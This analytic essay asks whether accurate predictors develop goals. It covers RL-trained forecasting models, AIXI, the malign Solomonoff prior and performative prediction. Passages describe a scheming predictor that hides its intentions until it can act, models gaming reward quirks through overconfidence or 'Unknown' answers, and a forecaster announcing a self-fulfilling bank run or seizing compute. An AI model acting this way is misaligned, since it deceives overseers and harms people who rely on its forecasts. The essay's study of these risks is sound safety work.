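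But the grading checks only answers. The two forecasters with different rules give the same answers to every question as long as they can only calculate. Making both more accurate would not reveal which one would force the event. According to a footnote in the supplement, people can be taught to drive whatever their destination, and the same goes for thinking. Skill at choosing calculations would be useful for almost any goal, so we learn little about a system's goal by finding that it has this skill.

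### Choices and habits

"Choice" may be the wrong word for much of this. When a network uses attention, it computes a number for each part of its input and turns those numbers into weights that add up to 1. It does this by raising e to each number and dividing each result by the total, so three words with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It then takes a weighted average. It never works out what would happen if it used different weights. If the world changed so that the third word mattered most, a network whose training had ended would keep giving that word a weight of about 0.09 until something in its input changed the numbers. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the attention weights alone show no agency, though the network together with its training may pass.

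Training could in principle determine all the choices about what to compute. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) argues that designers should usually not want a program that works out the best computation each time, because working that out also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian proposed looking instead for the best *program* that a given machine can run, a standard they call *bounded optimality*. Such a program may contain simple rules, like a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead, that are right on average and that the program never reconsiders. They cite with approval Dennett's conclusion about a philosophy department's procedure for admitting PhD students, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

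A strong predictor might then be a large collection of good habits, like the spider, whose web catches flies because earlier webs did. We could test this by changing the penalties for computation. Suppose the penalty for calculation A rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so that its value is −0.01. A forecaster that works out values, and has information about the change, switches to B at once. One that has learned to run A on questions of this type keeps running it until further training stops it. The second forecaster also wouldn't break into anyone's computers, because it has no habit of doing so.

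Langosco replies to this sort of objection that habits are narrow. He argues that training in very hard domains strongly favours generality, and that systems that reason about consequences are general in a way that collections of heuristics are not. This is partly right, since nobody has a habit for a question unlike any they have seen, and the forecaster with the two hidden coins needed to see that the first calculation was worth doing only because of the second. But habits can be quite general too ("if two unknowns decide the answer, work out both"), and a system can plan its calculations in detail while relying on habit for which sorts of thing count as a calculation.

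### What gradient descent would remove

The main dispute in the comments on Langosco's notes is about whether ordinary training would ever produce a predictor that steers the world. The commenter who defended ordinary training put the case mathematically. Predictors can affect the data on which people later train them. Write L_m(μ) for the loss of predictor μ on data from a world where predictor m is in use. When gradient descent adjusts μ, it treats that data as given, and so gives μ no credit for making the world easier to predict. On the commenter's account, training therefore favours a low value of

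L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min over m of L_μ(m),

which is how much worse μ does than the best possible predictor in the world that μ has helped to create. Take the event with a 60% chance. An honest forecaster has a loss of 0.24, and no rival with the same information can do better, so L* is 0. If the forecaster forces the event, its loss falls to 0, but so does the best rival's, and L* is still 0. Forcing the event has gained it nothing.

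Langosco answered that a predictor could still exploit L* by taking over its own input and filling it with random noise, so that no rival could beat it, or by seizing extra computing power to outperform every rival. The commenter replied that the rivals would get the extra computing power too, and that training would never settle on the noise strategy. A predictor that had made its input almost random could either add more noise or learn to predict the little pattern that remained. Gradient descent rewards only the second, which moves the predictor away from the noise strategy.

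Langosco had assumed that the predictor trains on a fixed set of data it cannot affect. The worry was that a very capable system would not need practice, because it could work out how to influence the world from its general knowledge and succeed on its first try after deployment.

The commenter repeated that gradient descent would weaken any part of the network that gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Langosco replied that a schemer would behave just like a harmless predictor during training, because at first it would be too weak to find a better strategy than predicting well, and by the time it could find one, it would also be able to hide its intentions.

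The commenter thought that this argument would apply equally well to outcomes that nobody expects. For example, good behaviour in training doesn't rule out a predictor that crashes, or shows a picture of a paperclip, as soon as people put it to use. The commenter also asked how a perfect schemer could arise. Gradient descent works in small steps, so an imperfect schemer must come first, one that can't reliably tell whether it is still in training. It might sometimes mistake training for the real world and distort a prediction to influence events. That prediction would be less accurate, so training would weaken whatever produced it. The commenter added that learning not to scheme is easier than learning to scheme and hide it. Langosco had by then agreed that no theorem supported the argument and claimed much less certainty than a theorem would give.

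The commenter seems right that gradient descent would catch a scheming model that developed gradually and sometimes made mistakes. The comparison with a crash is less convincing, because a hidden instruction to crash does nothing to improve predictions, so training would not favor it. Training would favor machinery that weighs computations by their results, and a capable predictor would use that machinery all the time. Langosco's argument needs this machinery to start considering outside actions later. Gradient descent doesn't prevent that, since training never penalizes a system for an option it has not yet considered, but the thread doesn't show that it is likely.

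### Models trained to forecast

When Langosco's notes appeared, people could argue only in general terms about whether training rewards a predictor's choice of thoughts. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast, and this training clearly does reward the choice of thoughts. The model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the reward for the final probability strengthens or weakens everything in the chain.

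The most fully described example is in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing and gave it 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, along with news headlines from before each forecast date. In a second experiment they added 100,000 program-generated questions. The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeated exposure would have taught it the outcomes. Its reward was minus the Brier loss, or −1 if it failed to give a valid probability.

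They tested the model on 1,265 later questions. The trained model's figures combine seven of its forecasts for each question. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after this training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
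| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved the model's predictions, but the betting market's were still much better. In a simulation where each model bet on one share per question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

We learn more about goals from the failures. One common training method, GRPO, has the model write several chains of reasoning for the same question, then makes the words in the better-scoring chains more likely and those in the others less likely. It divides the difference between each chain's score and the average by the spread of the scores. With this method, the model's forecasts became more extreme. It put 39.3% of them below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. In one case it wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1".

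A proper scoring rule can lead to this. For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model writes two chains of reasoning, one ending in a forecast of 100% and the other in a forecast of 90%.

- If the event happens, the rewards are 0 and −0.01. The bold forecast is 0.005 above the average.
- If it does not, the rewards are −1 and −0.81. The bold forecast is 0.095 below the average.

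Over many such questions, the bold forecast's average advantage is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005, so training should discourage it. But dividing by the spread turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, which makes the average advantage 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training strongly encourages it. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

The researchers rewarded the model for honest probabilities, but it learned to exaggerate because of a detail in how the program adjusted the parameters. This counts against the idea that a predictor trained for accuracy ends up wanting accuracy. It also suggests that a proper scoring rule alone does not determine what a system will do. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that forecasts close to 0% or 100% are probably a sign that a model is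 not really searching and reasoning.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a different shortcut. On questions with open-ended answers, a model trained with only a Brier-type reward answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. Correct guesses made with low confidence earned very little reward, so training did little to encourage guessing. When the researchers added a reward for correct answers, the figure fell to about 4% and accuracy improved. A system with the goal of predicting accurately would be unlikely to answer "Unknown" so often, so the behaviour looks more like a habit that the reward happened to support.

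We should also be careful about inferring goals from the words "reinforcement learning". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a scheme in which a model picks answer a with probability p_a and gets the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average adjustment to the parameters is

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)².

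This is half of an ordinary gradient descent step on the Brier loss. So for a model that answers in one go, reinforcement learning and ordinary training on known answers can push the parameters in the same direction on average. The two methods differ when the model takes intermediate steps. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), ordinary training optimises the forecasts themselves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises whole sequences of steps and may change what the model does along the way.

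Newer systems have more to choose from. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions about future events and lets them search for information. The training treats each search query as the model's action and the returned text as the environment's output, so it adjusts how the model searches. The forecasts improved over successive days of training.

*AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecaster with tools and a notebook, and proves that maximising its forecasting reward is the same as minimising the sum of two gaps. The *information gap* is the score lost by not finding things out, and the *reporting gap* is the score lost by not reporting the probability that the information supports. In the example with two calculations, ignoring any penalty for running them, a forecaster that fails to run A loses 0.09 to the information gap. If it runs A and reports 1.0 when the result supports 0.9, it loses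 0.01 to the reporting gap. Deciding what to look up therefore affects the reward in its own right, much as Branwen and Langosco said it would.

These models support the claims that prediction requires choices about computation and that training can reward good ones. They are much weaker evidence on whether a predictor would also choose to act on the outside world. Turtel and colleagues' model read a fixed set of headlines and answered questions whose outcomes were already settled, so it could not influence them. The study measured accuracy, calibration and trading profit, which don't show whether a model would try to change an outcome if it could. A more direct test would put a trained forecaster in a sealed environment with a tool that can change the outcome it has to predict, and check whether it uses the tool more often than the same model did before it was trained to forecast.

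## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: one world model, with and without a goal

The argument from internal decisions starts from the fact that real predictors have limited computing power. To see how much depends on that limit, we can look at a predictor without it. Ray Solomonoff defined one mathematically in 1964. Nobody could build it, but mathematicians have proved exact theorems about it. Marcus Hutter later turned it into an agent by adding a reward and a search over actions, so we can compare nearly the same world model with and without a goal.

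### Every program that fits the data

Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s, perhaps from a camera, and the task is to give the probability that the next bit is 1. *Solomonoff induction* does this in four steps:

1. Take every program that can run on some fixed general-purpose computer.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
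3. Drop every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next, and divide by the total weight of those that print either 0 or 1.

If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses the string 0101 as an example. Suppose only two programs fit it. One repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long, and the other prints 0101 and then only 1s and is 14 bits long. (The lengths are invented, and in reality infinitely many programs fit.) The first has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. If the next bit is 0, the second program no longer fits.

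Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that a weighted mixture of predictors does almost as well as any predictor in it. The mixture's probability for the data is the sum of each predictor's probability multiplied by its starting weight, w. Under the logarithmic score, the mixture's total loss can therefore exceed any one predictor's by at most −log w. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is 100 bits, however long the data are.

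No computer can carry out this procedure. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor could eventually learn every computable pattern. We could run it and, at each step, write down a bit it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, because we computed it by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it.

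Solomonoff induction runs every program for as long as the program takes. Because its computation is unlimited, it never chooses what to attend to, what to work out next or whether to stop. The first of the five steps from prediction to wanting therefore fails for it, so accurate prediction doesn't logically require choices about computation. But a real machine can only approximate Solomonoff induction and has to leave out most of the programs, so it must make these choices.

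### A reward and a search

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines Solomonoff induction with decision theory to define an agent called AIXI. The programs in the mixture now take AIXI's actions as input and output its observations and rewards. AIXI drops the programs whose output doesn't match its history and weights the rest by length, as before. It then works out which action leads to the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose its later actions to maximize that reward.

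The whole definition fits on one line, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out. Leaving out some of the indices, the action at step k is

arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum is the world model. It covers the programs q that fit a given course of events, and ℓ(q) is the length of q. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this sum as Solomonoff's prior generalised to include actions. The other sums average over what the environment might do. The rewards r define the goal, and each "max" picks the action that best serves it.

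Suppose a world model gives a 0.9 chance that a light will be on after action a, and a 0.2 chance after action b.

| Action | Chance that the light is on | Value if the goal is "on" | Value if the goal is "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent with the goal "on" picks a, and an agent with the goal "off" picks b, although they make exactly the same predictions.

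A programmer who has a predictor can build the agent in three lines:

```
while True:
    action = max(actions, key=lambda a: predict(history, a, goal))
    history += [action, perform(action)]
```

Here `predict` returns the probability of the goal after an action, and `perform` carries out the action and returns what happened. The programmer supplies the goal, the list of possible actions and the connection to the world, but doesn't change the code of `predict`. If someone swaps the wires so that b usually turns the light on, and the predictor learns this, the loop switches from a to b, so the loop is an agent by the test of Kentonand colleagues. The predictor's probabilities change because the facts have changed, and they would be the same if nobody acted on them. Three lines of code can therefore turn a predictor into an agent, which is important for safety because somebody will probably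 write them. But this shows what users can do with a predictor, and gives no reason to think that the predictor wanted anything beforehand.

The three lines also assume that the predictor can estimate what would happen if somebody acted. A predictor that has only watched a street will give a high chance of rain when people carry umbrellas, so an agent that wants rain and relies on this predictor might carry an umbrella, which would not make it rain. AIXI avoids this problem because its programs take actions as input. For longer plans, a real agent also has to choose which sequences of actions to examine, and those choices serve the goal the programmer typed in.

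Curiosity can also come from the reward and the search. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores without being separately told to, because information tends to raise its later rewards. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.6, and a new lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal chances. With one pull left, the familiar lever is the best choice, since the new one gives only 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, pulling the familiar lever twice gives 1.2. Trying the new one first gives a total of 2 if it gives 1 each time, and 0.6 if it gives 0 and the agent switches back. The average is 1.3, so a planner tries the new lever. A predictor with the same world model estimates an expected reward of 0.6 for the familiar lever and 0.5 for the new one, but doesn't choose between them.

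Bad starting beliefs can harm an agent more than they harm a predictor, because an agent's choices affect what it learns. Changing the fixed computer in step 1 changes the lengths of all the programs, but it shifts the guarantees for Solomonoff induction only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that nobody has proved anything similar for AIXI, and that an unlucky or hostile choice of computer can make it misbehave drastically. The lever example suggests why. If the starting weights give the new lever only a 1% chance of giving a reward, trying it first is worth about 0.61 over two pulls, so the agent leaves it alone and gets no evidence that the weights were wrong. A predictor with the same weights would correct them as soon as it saw somebody else pull the lever.

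### An agent that predicts itself

Predicting and choosing are harder to separate in Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues designed to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning (*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, 2023). Self-AIXI uses one mixture of programs to predict its environment and another to predict its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and uses that choice to update its predictions of its own behaviour.

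Suppose the agent has two moves to make. If it starts with a, then c earns 1 and d earns nothing. If it starts with b, it earns 0.4 whatever it does next. At first it has no information about its own habits and predicts c and d with equal probability, so it values a at 0.5 and b at 0.4. It takes a, and then c, because c pays more. After seeing this a few times, it might predict c with a probability of 0.8, and it would then value a at 0.8. It now takes account of its second move when it makes the first, although it never searches more than one move ahead.

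Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected rewards approach AIXI's over time. The proof needs an assumption about how the agent would fare after actions it doesn't usually take, and they conjecture that this assumption holds outside some exotic cases. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in two.

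Self-AIXI learns what to expect of itself by repeatedly picking the action with the highest estimated reward. Once it is mature, an observer might describe it as simply doing what it expects itself to do. But if it just acted out its predictions, without choosing by estimated reward, it would have no tendency to prefer c to d.

### World models inside agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent can't be good at many tasks without having learned how its environment works. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state must stay fixed. The agent must also accept a wide range of goals, each made up of at most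 n sub-goals, and its chance of achieving any of them must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A δ of 0 means the agent performs perfectly, and a δ of 1 guarantees nothing. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's internal workings or training.

The proof describes how to infer the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. In the example of the light, an experimenter who doesn't know the 0.9 could ask the agent to take action a ten times, switching the light off in between, and let it choose whether to aim for the light coming on at most r times or more than r times. Richens and colleagues set up such choices so that the agent's actions reveal which goal it is pursuing. When r is small, a perfect agent chooses "more than r". It switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of successes, which here is 9. The experimenter can work out from this that P lies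 between 9/11 and 10/11, or about 0.82 and 0.91. With 100 trials, the switch comes at 90 and narrows the range to between 0.89 and 0.90.

If the agent is imperfect, the switch may come a little early or late. The theorem says that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.9, this gives the following limits:

| Number of sub-goals, n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
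|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 | 0.042 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must therefore have an accurate world model if its tasks are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit on the error for 101 sub-goals and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005. That is nearly five times P, so the agent might have learned almost nothing about such events.

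The result also fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved separately that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect. An agent that only has to turn the light on at the next step must know that a is better than b, but it would act the same way if the chances were 0.51 and 0.50.

The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the tasks the agents had learned to handle.

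The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent contains a world model. The converse, that a sufficiently good world model contains an agent, is false, because the table for the light is a complete model of its tiny environment and selects nothing. The method also requires the experimenter to set the agent's goals before inferring anything from its choices. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A proof that strong predictors become agents would have to derive a preference between outcomes from accurate predictions. The agents with the goals "on" and "off" make all the same predictions, so the proof couldn't rely on predictions alone and would need a further premise about how the predictor produces them.

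### Reasoners inside the programs

Solomonoff induction has an odd feature that complicates its role as the example of a predictor without goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of the programs in the mixture would contain beings with goals of their own, and that these beings could distort its predictions. Xu's essay sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The weights depend on a program's length and not on its running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years still gets a high weight.
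2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve.
3. They discover that their laws of physics are simple, and conclude that their universe has a high weight in the mixtures that people in other universes might use to make decisions.
4. They work out which part of their universe supplies the program's output, and make it match the data that such people would see. Their program therefore keeps fitting the data.
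5. When an important decision comes up, they change the output to influence it.

Xu guesses that a program for such a universe might need only 10 to 1,000 bytes, whereas the data behind an important decision would contain about a million bytes of information.

Suppose the beings' program is three bits shorter than the best honest program, and both have fitted every bit so far. Their weights are then still 8 to 1. If the beings output a 1 where the honest program prints a 0, the mixture gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. The next observation refutes the beings' program, but by then somebody may have acted on the forecast.

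A program containing a civilisation could be shorter than the honest program, because the honest program has to simulate our universe and then pick out one camera on one planet, which takes many bits. The beings in the civilisation can work out for themselves where important decisions happen, so their program needn't contain that information. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes how this argument partly persuaded a sceptic. Solomonoff induction gives low probability to its data coming from a decision-maker's sensors rather than the inside of a star, so it gives too much weight to explanations that involve somebody's interest in decision-makers. Xu guesses that beings who concentrate on the mixtures and decisions that matter to them gain a factor of a billion to a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits.

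One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns against its users must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu replies that nobody has to write the change of behaviour into the program, because the beings decide on it themselves.

The performance guarantee is a better objection. A reviewer of Xu's essay pointed out that the mixture's total extra loss has a fixed limit, so with enough data the beings run out of opportunities to distort its predictions. In the example, they added about 3.2 bits to its loss and then had no weight left. A defender of the argument answered that they could save their one distortion for a decision that can't be undone. The reviewer also noted that the guarantee applies only to data from a computable source, which excludes a world whose events depend on the mixture's own forecasts.

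*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* also objects that the beings could not do what the argument requires, because they could never find out which part of their universe supplies the output. Nothing inside a simulated world depends on what the program prints, so its inhabitants get no evidence about the output. Christiano replied that they could write their message in many likely places at once, and that the honest program has a similar problem, since a particular camera on Earth is also a very unlikely place to read from.

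*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that beings in a computable universe can influence the ideal mixture but can't work out how it will be used, because they can't simulate anybody who uses an uncomputable method. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence it, because a practical method would favour fast programs and a program that runs a whole universe is very slow. A commenter replied that the beings may not need a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust without building a copy of it.

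Wyeth guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign in practice, because the argument depends on many conditions all being true. For instance, the beings must evolve fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and care enough about other universes to use it on them. This seems right to me, and no real predictor can run universes anyway. The reviewer who thought the argument more robust replied that a very capable predictor could infer what such beings would do without simulating them. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) also holds that the argument does not really depend on Solomonoff induction.

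If the argument does work, the mixture's forecasts could depend on their effects, even though the four steps of Solomonoff induction contain no goal and the mixture gains nothing from any outcome. Beings inside the programs would choose what to output by working out how people will react. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the mixture would then count as an agent to the extent that those programs carry weight. The goals would belong to the beings, though, and need not have anything to do with accurate prediction.

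## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

Investors ask a trusted oracle whether a share price will rise tomorrow. They buy if it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, and sell if it forecasts a fall, which pushes the price down. Either forecast would be a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct once people have heard it and reacted to it.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Here it does, so accuracy alone no longer determines the answer. The oracle influences events by answering, so it doesn't need an unusual option such as breaking into other computers.

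A 2012 taxonomy of oracle designs on LessWrong claimed that very powerful predictors would show goal-seeking behaviour because their predictions can change the outcome. With enough data, a predictor would model a world that includes itself and the people who question it. The probability it gives to an event would then depend on what people do when they see that probability. According to the taxonomy, such a predictor in effect selects predictions that make themselves accurate, so it has an implicit goal of making the world match its predictions.

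Commenters doubted the last step. One objected that systems like Solomonoff induction treat correct and incorrect predictions symmetrically. Solomonoff induction never compares a future in which it is right with one in which it is wrong. Another commenter thought the loop showed only that the predictor's program was incomplete. If announcing a probability p makes the event's probability p, every answer is correct. If the event is certain when p is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise, no answer is correct. In both cases, the programmers have to add a rule for what to output. They could tell the predictor to maximise its expected accuracy, which would give it a goal, or to print "LOOPY" whenever the right answer depends too much on the answer it gives. The commenters seem right, because the taxonomy's argument shows that a prediction can depend on its own effects, but not that the predictor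 chooses it for those effects.

### The Predict-O-Matic

The AI researcher Abram Demski returned to the problem in 2019 with a short story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. One worry in the story is that stocks will rise because the machine predicts they will. John_Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its world model might contain an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would treat it like any other object, much as a trainee neuroscientist has to learn about her own brain from the outside.

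John_Maxwell compares the machine to a stock analyst who thinks that Acme Corp is overvalued. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst notices that it would make investors sell, and Acme would then no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. John_Maxwell thinks this check is an extra function that somebody would have to build. A machine that is still working out its forecast doesn't have the forecast as an input. It could try to simulate itself, but the simulation would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end, unless the machine used a rough model of itself.

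One commenter answered that training favours simple networks. A network that needs both machinery for predicting and a model of that machinery could save space by using the same part for both, and it would then identify the machinery in its world model with itself. Another disagreement arose from different assumptions about training. John_Maxwell had in mind a machine that learns from a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, which its forecasts can't affect. The other commenter imagined a company that lets the machine forecast, waits to see what happens and then scores it. Under that training, a machine that finds fixed points would do better than one that doesn't. John_Maxwell accepted this but thought such training was closer to reinforcement learning.

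A third commenter showed that a machine can end up making self-fulfilling prophecies without any model of itself. Suppose each round ends in A or B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often B occurs and predicts B that often. If it predicts B in a fraction q of rounds, B occurs in a fraction q + 0.01(1 − q), which is slightly more than q. So it keeps raising its estimate and predicting B more often, until it always predicts B.

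A rough model of itself could also mislead the machine. In another commenter's example, the machine believes that "the box on the desk", which is the machine itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Somebody asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. It works out that the box would give a low figure, because the owner would then switch to paper and need paperclips. The machine gives that figure because it is self-fulfilling and therefore correct. Its belief about itself comes true even though it has no goal of producing paperclips. The example doesn't explain why a machine would form such an odd belief. But in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell granted that belief in very accurate predictors could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies.

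### Choosing an extreme and drifting to one

Suppose that when the oracle announces a probability p that a share will rise, the share rises with probability

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

In this invented example, traders exaggerate whatever forecast they hear. Announcing a 60% chance of a rise makes the actual chance 64.8%, and announcing 40% makes it 35.2%. The curve is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the announced chance and f(p) is the actual chance that results. The two are equal at the fixed points, where f(p) = p. This equation factorises to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1.

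The expected Brier loss of announcing p is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), which simplifies here to 4p²(1 − p)².

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An honest announcement of 0.5 has the worst expected score. A forecaster that chooses its announcement for accuracy will say 0, after which the share is certain to fall, or 1, after which it is certain to rise.

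Now take a forecaster that makes no such choice. It announces 0.55, and its engineers record how often the share rises over many similar days. They then retrain it on the new data alone, so that it announces the recorded frequency, and repeat the process. Its announcements run 0.55, 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.92, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. Starting from 0.45, they would fall to 0 in the same way. The slope of f at 0.5 is 1.5, so each retraining multiplies a small deviation from 0.5 by about 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small deviations from those values shrink towards zero.

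The two forecasters reach the same outcome, but only the first does so by comparing the results of possible announcements and picking the best. The second reports a frequency, and the engineers fit it to the latest data. Neither step involves comparing a world where the share surely rises with one where it might not. The loop as a whole still moves the market to an extreme and returns it there after a small disturbance. Inspecting the forecaster alone would not reveal this, because the cause is partly in the traders and partly in the retraining schedule.

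Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes *performative*. For example, a bank that judges a borrower likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties such a model can have. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that neither property implies the other. In the share example, all three fixed points are performatively stable, but only 0 and 1 are optimal. The fixed point at 0.5 counts as stable even though the slightest error sends retraining away from it.

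Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.1 × (p − 0.5) when the forecaster announces p. The stable forecast is about 0.722, because announcing it makes the coin land heads with that same probability. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected loss, is 0.75, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin slightly more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. The difference is tiny, with an expected loss of 0.2000 for the optimal forecast and 0.2006 for the stable one.

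Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. If the conditions fail, retraining may never converge.

### What accuracy rewards

A forecaster that chooses forecasts only to maximize its score would almost always give a dishonest one when its forecasts affect the outcome, according to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). The paper considers an expert, human or machine, that knows exactly how people will react to each forecast and picks the one with the best expected score. An honest forecast in this setting is a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the expert's beliefs after people react to it. For any strictly proper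 scoring rule, there are reactions under which the only fixed point isn't the best-scoring forecast. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

For the Brier score with two outcomes, we can see why by changing an honest forecast p slightly. The slope of the expected loss at p is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is how strongly the world reacts to a small change in the forecast. This slope is zero only if the world doesn't react or p is exactly one half. Otherwise, the forecaster can improve its expected score by moving away from the honest forecast, as it does in the coin example by exaggerating.

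Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, and the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points, where the announced probability of a run equals the resulting probability, are 10%, 60% and 90%. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that chooses its forecasts to minimize expected loss would therefore announce a certain run and very probably cause one. If a forecaster instead starts at 50% and is repeatedly retrained to report the last frequency it saw, its forecast drifts down to 10%, and the bank probably survives.

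To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random reactions to forecasts in a world with five possible outcomes. For each reaction, they computed the best forecast under a version of the Brier score, and 948 gave a result within their time limit. On average, the distance between the announced and true probabilities (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) was 0.10. For a quarter of the reactions, it was more than 0.138. These are toy worlds in which the forecast can have a large influence, so we can't infer from them how far a real forecaster would deviate.

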